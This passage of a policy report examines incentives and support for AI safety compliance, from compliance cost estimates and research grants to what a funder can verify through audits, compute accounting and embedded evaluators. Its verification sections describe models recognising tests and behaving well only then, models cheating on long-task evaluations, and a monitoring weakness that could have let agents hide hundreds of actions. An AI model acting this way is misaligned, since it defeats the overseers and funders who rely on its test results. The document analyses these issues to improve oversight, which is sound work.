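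Some poorer states see AI safety as their own concern. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, called for companies to test AI systems before release and give independent experts access. They also called for common standards that would give every country the expertise to evaluate models, and an international institution with the power to carry out checks. Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту* reports that the United States, Britain and China did not sign. Countries that already want testing should need a smaller payment to accept it, and help with expertise may be enough for some of them.

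The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A deal that trades capacity for safety would suit these different priorities. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, as presented in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, adds that countries need to build capacity and "not access alone", so a discount on a foreign company's chatbot would do little to meet that need.

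The usual answer to recipients' objection is to give them a share of control. They hold half the seats on the ozone fund's committee, for example. Gomes proposes letting regional bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations certify compliance, settle disputes and adapt the standards, and funding national institutions that could test models themselves. This should make the rules more acceptable and give smaller states access to shared expertise, but it could weaken enforcement if neighbours are reluctant to find each other in breach.

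Dennis and colleagues point out that powerful states could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests, and that a donor may see this pressure as the purpose of the scheme. Seats on a committee cannot fully remove this conflict. The more a country depends on foreign chips, the more likely it is to comply when threatened with losing them, and the more reason it has to reject the offer.

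Poorer states have the most formal equality at the UN, but it moves slowly. The second Global Dialogue will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder. Smaller groups can act faster. France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in its discussions with advanced economies in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The poorest countries, which the UN fund is meant to serve first, were not included.

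## Support for smaller AI developers

Smaller AI developers can get grants, cheap computing power, free tools and legal guidance. Most of this help pays for safety research or makes an existing law easier to follow. Very little of it rewards a developer for meeting a safety standard that it would otherwise ignore.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, priced the strictest draft of the European Union's AI Act then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would put five extra staff on safety evaluations for at least three months, hire outside evaluators and document its work. The cost depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

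| | Model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger model takes about 33 times the investment of the smaller one, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. Documentation and quality management costs are fixed, and evaluation costs are partly fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's budget.

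Even the smaller model in this estimate costs about €61 million to build, including €41 million for a year's staff, which The Future Society based on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. A lab with a tenth of that staff budget would invest about €23 million, and compliance would add 3.5%. However, the estimate uses San Francisco salaries, which are usually two to three times European ones. It also omits the cost of protecting the model's weights against theft and the sales a lab loses while it tests. The Future Society used its figures to argue for stricter rules.

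Estimates of compliance costs for companies that build AI products vary much more. In 2021 the European Commission estimated a maximum of around €10,000 for a high-risk system, one that could seriously affect people's safety, health or rights. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate of up to €400,000, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one of up to 17% of a system's total cost.

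Much of the difference probably depends on which procedures the company already has. The €10,000 figure assumes it follows standard business procedures. A company that has to set up a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product, would pay roughly €330,000 for that alone, according to The Future Society. Small companies expect to pay up to €200,000 a year, according to Digital Poland's *We are at risk of regulatory failure* (2025).

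Nobody has yet been able to check these predictions. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that there were no reliable calculations because most of the Act did not yet apply. The European Union has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research finding that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and raised production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%. These averages are small, but the costs fell mainly on small firms, and large firms benefited as the market became more concentrated. If AI rules have the same effect, a uniform standard would strengthen the leading labs, and governments would have a reason to support smaller labs even when those labs could afford to comply.

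### Grants for research

The UK's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing power, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Researchers from any field can apply. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the first recipients came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

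Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with charitable donors in late 2023. The fund supports independent research and standardised evaluations by outsiders. It has had more than $10 million in funding, and it chose its latest recipients from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

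Both funds pay for research, and recipients must do the work they proposed. A lab does not have to test its own models or withhold a dangerous one to qualify. Funding research this way suits safety research, which is a best-shot public good, but it leaves small labs free to ignore the results.

Paying for compliance itself would not require a much larger budget. By The Future Society's figures, the Alignment Project's first round of funding would have covered the full €823,662 for each of more than 30 labs. But that sum would not compensate a lab for losing customers while it tested. Guaranteed reimbursement for tests would also give a lab no new reason to withhold a model that failed them.

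### Computing power and free tools

The EU's AI Factories give start-ups and other small companies access to public supercomputers. Their main purpose is to help European companies develop AI, so they are more industrial policy than safety policy. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper computing power can make a race to develop AI less safe when better performance makes safety harder to achieve.

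A programme could restrict free computing time to safety tests, but this would often be worth little to a lab, because the computing for tests like AISI's simulated attack is cheap. Lending the lab expert testers would save it far more.

Ready-made tests and tools spread a fixed cost across many developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. A small lab that uses such a test doesn't need to hire virologists to write its own.

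Some companies also release safeguard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download to screen users' prompts to another model and that model's answers. Such a filter is useful to a developer that runs its model on its own servers, but much less useful to one that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out.

Other tools help companies work out what the law requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines software that checks a developer's questionnaire answers or uploaded documents against the Act. The result depends on what the developer enters, so a checker may help an honest company that cannot afford a lawyer, but a funder could not use the result as proof of compliance.

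### Help with the rules

The AI Act requires authorities to support small and medium-sized companies, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes. Those with an office or branch in the EU get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. Authorities should also answer their questions promptly. The original Act lets companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below €2 million use a simplified quality management system.

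In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this simplified system to all small and medium-sized companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The proposal also offered companies with up to 750 staff and a turnover of €150 million some relief on documentation and quality management, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. Unlike a grant, simplification may lower the cost of compliance by lowering the standard. If the simplified system misses a dangerous fault that the full one would have caught, the company saves money but its customers are exposed to the fault.

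Guidance may help small companies more than cash would. When the Commission asked a panel of them about the Act, 30% reported uncertainty about its scope and rules, and 18% had trouble getting standards, guidance or other tools. Only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. Most of the Act did not yet apply, however, and more companies may report a lack of resources once they face compliance costs.

Missing standards also make compliance more expensive. European standards bodies missed the August 2025 deadline for the technical standards for high-risk systems. The Commission surveyed organisations that had promised to apply parts of the Act early, and a fifth of the 44 respondents expected their compliance costs to be at least 80% higher without such standards. Digital Poland worries that small companies will have to pay even to read the standards, so publishing them for free would be a cheap subsidy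 to every company.

Support of this kind reduces the compliance gap, and developers that still do not comply face legal penalties. These can be weak for a small company. For small companies, Article 99 of the Act caps the fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000, less than the €200,000 a year that some small companies expect compliance to cost. The fine alone would not deter a company facing that cost, even if detection were certain, although authorities can also order a product off the market.

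*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and campaign groups. It identifies "calculated non-compliance" as one response to the EU AI Act and avoiding high-risk products altogether as another. Avoiding these products saves a company the cost of compliance and spares the public the risk, but it also deprives people of products that might have been safe and useful. The sample is too small to show how common either response is.

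### Exempting small developers

A government can spare small developers the cost of compliance, without spending money on subsidies, by exempting them. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

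| Duty | Revenue above $500 million | Lower revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the results of risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |

A smaller developer's report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to say whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York use the same revenue threshold, but neither requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

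Exempting a small developer is the better choice only when compliance costs more than its total worth to everyone, including the developer. In the opening example, compliance is worth 15 to others and leaves the lab 6 worse off, so an exemption saves the lab from that loss but gives up a total gain of 9. A conditional payment of 6 also spares the lab the loss and keeps the gain.

Revenue is an unreliable guide to that value. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the Illinois threshold, yet its GLM-5.3 model was good enough at hacking that the company delayed releasing the weights. A computing threshold can also miss later models like Kimi K2.5, which nearly matches an earlier leading model but apparently used far less computation.

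The computing threshold does at least exempt developers that are small in the ordinary sense. In 2023 The Future Society estimated that a model of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need an investment of about €2 billion. A company that can raise that much can probably afford an audit whatever its revenue, so the revenue threshold may mostly exempt well-funded companies that have not yet sold much.

Illinois also lets its agency charge large developers for the cost of running the law. A legislature could charge the companies with the most revenue a similar fee to pay for smaller developers' audits.

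### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

One lab can also help another directly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, might become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

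This would be a transfer in kind, and its most valuable part might be that OpenAI would stop competing. Suppose again that a lab's compliance cost is 10, of which 7 comes from losing ground to competitors while it tests. If its only serious competitor withdrew, the cost would fall to 3, which is less than the lab's own benefit of 4, so the lab would comply without payment.

However, the promise gives other labs only a weak incentive to be careful. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success, and the charter sets no penalty for refusing to help. A small lab could expect no help unless it was close to success. In that respect, the promise is more like a subsidy to the leader, which Jensen and colleagues favour in some cases, than support for a struggling lab that is behind.

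OpenAI may also have abandoned the commitment. The principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project, and Euronews (2026) interprets this as the end of the commitment. But the charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June. A rival would be unwise to rely on a promise whose status is so unclear, especially as OpenAI would now lose far more by stopping than it would have in 2018.

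### Paying small organisations to improve their security

British cyber security has a closer example of paying for compliance. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed standard with five technical controls against common attacks. An organisation can get the basic certificate through a verified self-assessment, or the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus, after an independent technical test. Certificates last a year.

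The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, created the Funded Cyber Essentials Programme for small organisations at high risk. At one stage it was open to legal-aid firms with 1 to 49 employees and to small charities that handle personal data, according to the NI Cyber Security Centre's *Funded Cyber Essentials Programme*. An expert reviewed each recipient's systems and helped install the security controls. Giving this help instead of cash left recipients little to divert, and it suited organisations that lacked expertise as well as money.

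The first round approved 369 applications, 78% from charities and 22% from legal-aid firms, according to *Helping vulnerable orgs ‘slam the door shut’ on most common cyber attacks* by IASME, the company that runs Cyber Essentials for the government. IASME says the vast majority found it easy to apply. That is encouraging about access, but these figures don't show how many recipients met the standard, how many kept it up when the certificate expired, or how many would have done the work anyway.

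The number of applications approved in that first round is also small compared with the whole scheme. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 basic certificates in the year to March 2025, about a hundred times as many.

Cyber Essentials protects organisations of all sizes, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, a summary of an official impact evaluation. The evaluation covers the whole scheme, so it is weak evidence about the effect of free help. Organisations that seek a certificate may also be more careful to begin with. In RUSI's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024), Joseph Jarnecki saw some promising results but thought take-up was too low to tell whether the scheme was good value for money.

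AI developers may respond less well to free help than these charities did. A charity that installs the controls mainly protects its own data and the people it serves, whereas a lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model mostly protects strangers and may lose a product if it acts on the result. An expert can reduce the cost of finding the problem without making the lab more willing to delay the release.

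### Finding out whether support changes anything

No published evaluation appears to compare AI developers that received help with similar ones that did not. Figures on money awarded, projects funded or companies admitted to a sandbox cannot show what difference the help made, because careful developers are probably the most likely to apply. The Future Society notes that developers already do some of what the draft Act would have required, such as training their models to avoid harmful speech. A subsidy for that work would pay developers for something they would do anyway.

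Research funders could find out fairly easily how much their grants add. The AI Safety Fund, for example, could check how many of the proposals it narrowly rejected went ahead with other money. If most did, the grants mainly replaced funding the researchers would have found elsewhere.

The effect on compliance is harder to measure because it requires a record of what each developer tested before it was offered help. The AI Act could then provide a comparison. Its original rules let companies with nine employees use a simplified quality management system but excluded those with eleven, though the two groups should be much alike. Inspecting both would show whether simplification led more companies to comply and whether it made their products less safe. Extending the simplified system to larger companies moves the cutoff to a size where there are fewer companies to compare.

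There are too few frontier developers for a comparison of this kind. A fund could instead check each lab's own record and pay only for tests the lab had not run on its previous model. That would avoid paying for tests the lab already runs, but a lab that expected the offer might delay improving its testing until someone else would pay for it.

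## What a funder could verify about AI safety compliance

A funder that pays for AI safety may want to know whether the recipient spent the money as agreed, whether it took the required steps, and whether its AI system is safer as a result.

Suppose a foundation gives a small lab $500,000 to test its next model's hacking ability. The lab must run ten simulated attacks and withhold the weights if the model completes more than three. The lab spends the whole grant on testers and rented chips, runs all ten attacks, and reports that the model completed two. Its accounts and test records are accurate. But the testers gave the model basic tools and only an hour per attack. With better tools and a full day per attack, it would have completed eight. The lab publishes the weights, and criminals give the model the better tools.

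The lab spent the money properly and took every required step, but the public is no safer than it would have been without the grant. This could happen without anyone cheating because the agreement didn't specify how hard the testers had to try.

### Accounts and documents

A financial audit can show whether the lab paid its testers. The auditor needs invoices, payroll records and bank statements, and the methods are well established. When engineers do both safety and capabilities work, it is harder to check how much of their pay was for safety, because the engineers fill in their own timesheets. Similarly, an invoice for rented chips shows how long the lab had them but not what it used them for.

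Financial auditors also miss frauds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Test reports, risk assessments and minutes of release decisions can show whether a lab took the required steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of one report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. This method can already be used if the company cooperates. A reviewer can find missing tests and contradictions, but may not notice invented results.

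Rerunning some of the tests would help. If a lab invented three of 20 results and an auditor reran five tests at random, the auditor would have a 60% chance of picking at least one invented result. With that chance of detection, the minimum payment in the opening example would be 10. The auditor would need access to the same version of the model that the lab tested.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, each relying less on the company's word than the one before. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates assume early investment in the necessary methods.

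| Level | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Negligence and selective reporting | Undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
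| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

An audit could cost more than the safety work it checks. The Future Society estimates total compliance costs of about €824,000 for its smaller model, which is probably less than the price of a level 2 audit. In the opening example, compliance produces a total gain of 9, so spending more than 9 on checking it would do more harm than good. A funder could reduce the average cost by using level 1 audits for most labs and level 2 audits for a few chosen at random.

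### Data centres and chips

A funder that pays a lab or state not to train certain models needs to know what the recipient's chips are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests first finding out where the chips are. Owners would register them, and inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count a random sample, and install cameras to make sure no chips left. This is technically possible now, and a registry would take less than a year to set up. The main difficulty is getting governments to let the inspectors in.

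Inspectors could still miss chips that nobody had declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 AI chips. They prefer tracking new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by measuring how long its signals take to reach servers in known places. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away.

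A verifier who has found a lab's chips still needs to learn what they compute. The lab could record every job and let the verifier check the records, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 650,000 chip-hours of permitted work, 70,000 remain unexplained. That is too little for a forbidden training run that needs 500,000 chip-hours, but enough for one that needs 50,000. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given model requires, so a gap too small for a forbidden run today may be large enough next year. Labs could also pool unexplained chip-hours from several sites.

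Compute accounting is not yet ready to be used against a determined cheat. The verifier might have to confirm the records by rerunning some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be hard to achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which analyses more than 20 verification mechanisms, explores sensors on the chips as another source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take a company's claims about its computing largely on trust.

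Records of chip use would do little to help a funder check whether a lab had tested its model, because tests like AISI's simulated attack use too little computing to stand out in the records of a lab that trains models.

### Why test scores are a poor basis for payment

Outside evaluators can test a model over the internet, much as a customer would use it, or with its safeguards switched off if the developer agrees. Several organisations already do this. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes evaluation as an immature science and cites AISI's 2024 statement that it cannot certify a system as safe.

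A model's evaluation score depends on how the evaluators set up the test, and even rewording the prompts can change it a lot. When METR (2026) measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete long software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. If a payment depended on such a score, the funder and the lab would have to agree in advance on what counted as cheating.

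Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. But failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the ability, and a lab that earned money from a low score would prefer that they not try hard.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects models' behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It would misbehave in only 1% of tests, so a funder with a 2% limit would pay.

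A system that passes its tests can become dangerous later. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change the risk without changing the model, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. An auditor with continuing access could check that the company still uses the version the auditor tested. If the lab publishes the weights, anyone with a copy of the tested file can confirm that the published one is identical. But users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so evaluators should test these models without safeguards.

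### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can see things that outside testers can't. At OpenAI, these include versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators with this access could discover that managers had ignored a bad test result, or that the company had tested one version and released another.

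The method is still at the pilot stage. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A funder that paid for the fixes on that evidence would be relying on the recipient's word.

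In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

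Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. But Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

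An evaluator's income can affect its independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation and also runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

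An outside funder could avoid this conflict by paying the evaluator directly, as the central pool in Gujarat did with auditors. Those auditors also received a bonus for accuracy, and a similar bonus for evaluators seems compatible with the letter's rule on payment if it depends on independent rechecks.

### Employees who report violations

Employees may know about problems that inspectors wouldn't think to ask about. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for verifying many kinds of claims, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes. A funder could set up a confidential reporting channel now, without access to the company's systems. Staff who used it would need protection from retaliation.

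Fear of dismissal could make a channel between a lab's employees and the funder's evaluators useless. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, a grant agreement should state what employees may tell the funder's evaluators.

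### Why small actors are a special case

Some checks should work better on small labs than on the leading companies. Scher and Thiergart judge verification methods by whether they could stop a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. A small lab can't afford that, so simpler checks may be enough. Small labs also have fewer models, whereas an audit of a large company's best-known product can miss a riskier model that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor can learn more about a whole company from a level 1 audit if the company does little besides developing the audited system.

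Other checks work less well. A few hundred rented chips are much harder to notice than a huge data centre. Hosting inspectors is also a heavier burden for a small lab. If an audit occupies two employees full-time for three months, a ten-person lab loses 20% of its staff, while a company of 2,000 loses 0.1%.

A small lab also has fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose each employee who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is more than 99% if 100 employees know, but only 40% if ten do. In a small team, managers can also more easily guess who spoke.

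Small labs often rent their computing power, sometimes abroad, and the cloud provider has records that the lab can't alter. A grant could require the lab to let the provider tell the funder how many chips the lab rented and for how long. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer places makes verification easier, and that people elsewhere could still use them through cloud services.

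A lab could secretly rent more chips from a second provider, but an auditor with full access to its bank statements might notice the payments. Providers may be unwilling to report on their customers, and local law may restrict what they can disclose. A poorer state that relies on foreign data centres may also object to a foreign company reporting on its public agencies.

### Which conditions a funder could use

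Whether a funder can verify a condition depends on whether a reliable method exists and on how much access the method needs. The table uses these criteria:

- **Now:** the funder can use an established method with public information, ordinary accounts or access to the model for testing.
- **With more access:** a method exists, but it requires internal records, interviews with staff, or information from suppliers that outsiders rarely get.
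- **Not yet:** no available method gives a reliable answer, even if the recipient cooperates fully.

| Condition for payment | Verifiable? | Means of checking, or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the grant on named testers and equipment | Now | Financial audit |
| Let a chosen evaluator run agreed tests before release | Now | The evaluator's own records |
| Wait 30 days after the tests before publishing the weights | Now | The publication date |
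| Publish a test report before a public agency buys an AI system | Now, if contracts are public | Comparison of contracts with reports |
| Keep using the model version and safeguards that the evaluator tested | With more access | Repeated checks of the live system |
| Follow the lab's own rules for approving a release | With more access | Internal records and interviews |
| Protect the weights from theft | With more access | Simulated break-ins and security inspections |
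| Train no model above an agreed size, for a small lab that rents chips | With more access | Cloud providers' records and bank statements |
| Train no model above an agreed size, for a state with its own chips | Not yet | The state could have secret chips |
| Build a model that behaves safely in all ordinary use | Not yet | Tests cover few situations, and models may recognise them |
| Keep an open-weight model safe after release | Not yet | Users can change it |

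A funder can currently verify only conditions about spending or steps taken, and meeting them does not prove that a system is safer. The funder therefore has to choose steps that are likely to reduce harm and describe them precisely. The agreement for the $500,000 grant, for example, could have let an independent evaluator choose the tools and required a full day for each attack.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. A funder could apply this by asking the lab to claim, for instance, that its model cannot complete more than three of the attacks even with the best available tools. The evaluator would then have to look for evidence against the claim instead of just confirming that the tests took place.

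A funder could also make access a condition of payment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, and a funder could likewise withhold the next payment. The funder would know about a refusal immediately, even if it never found out what the lab was hiding.
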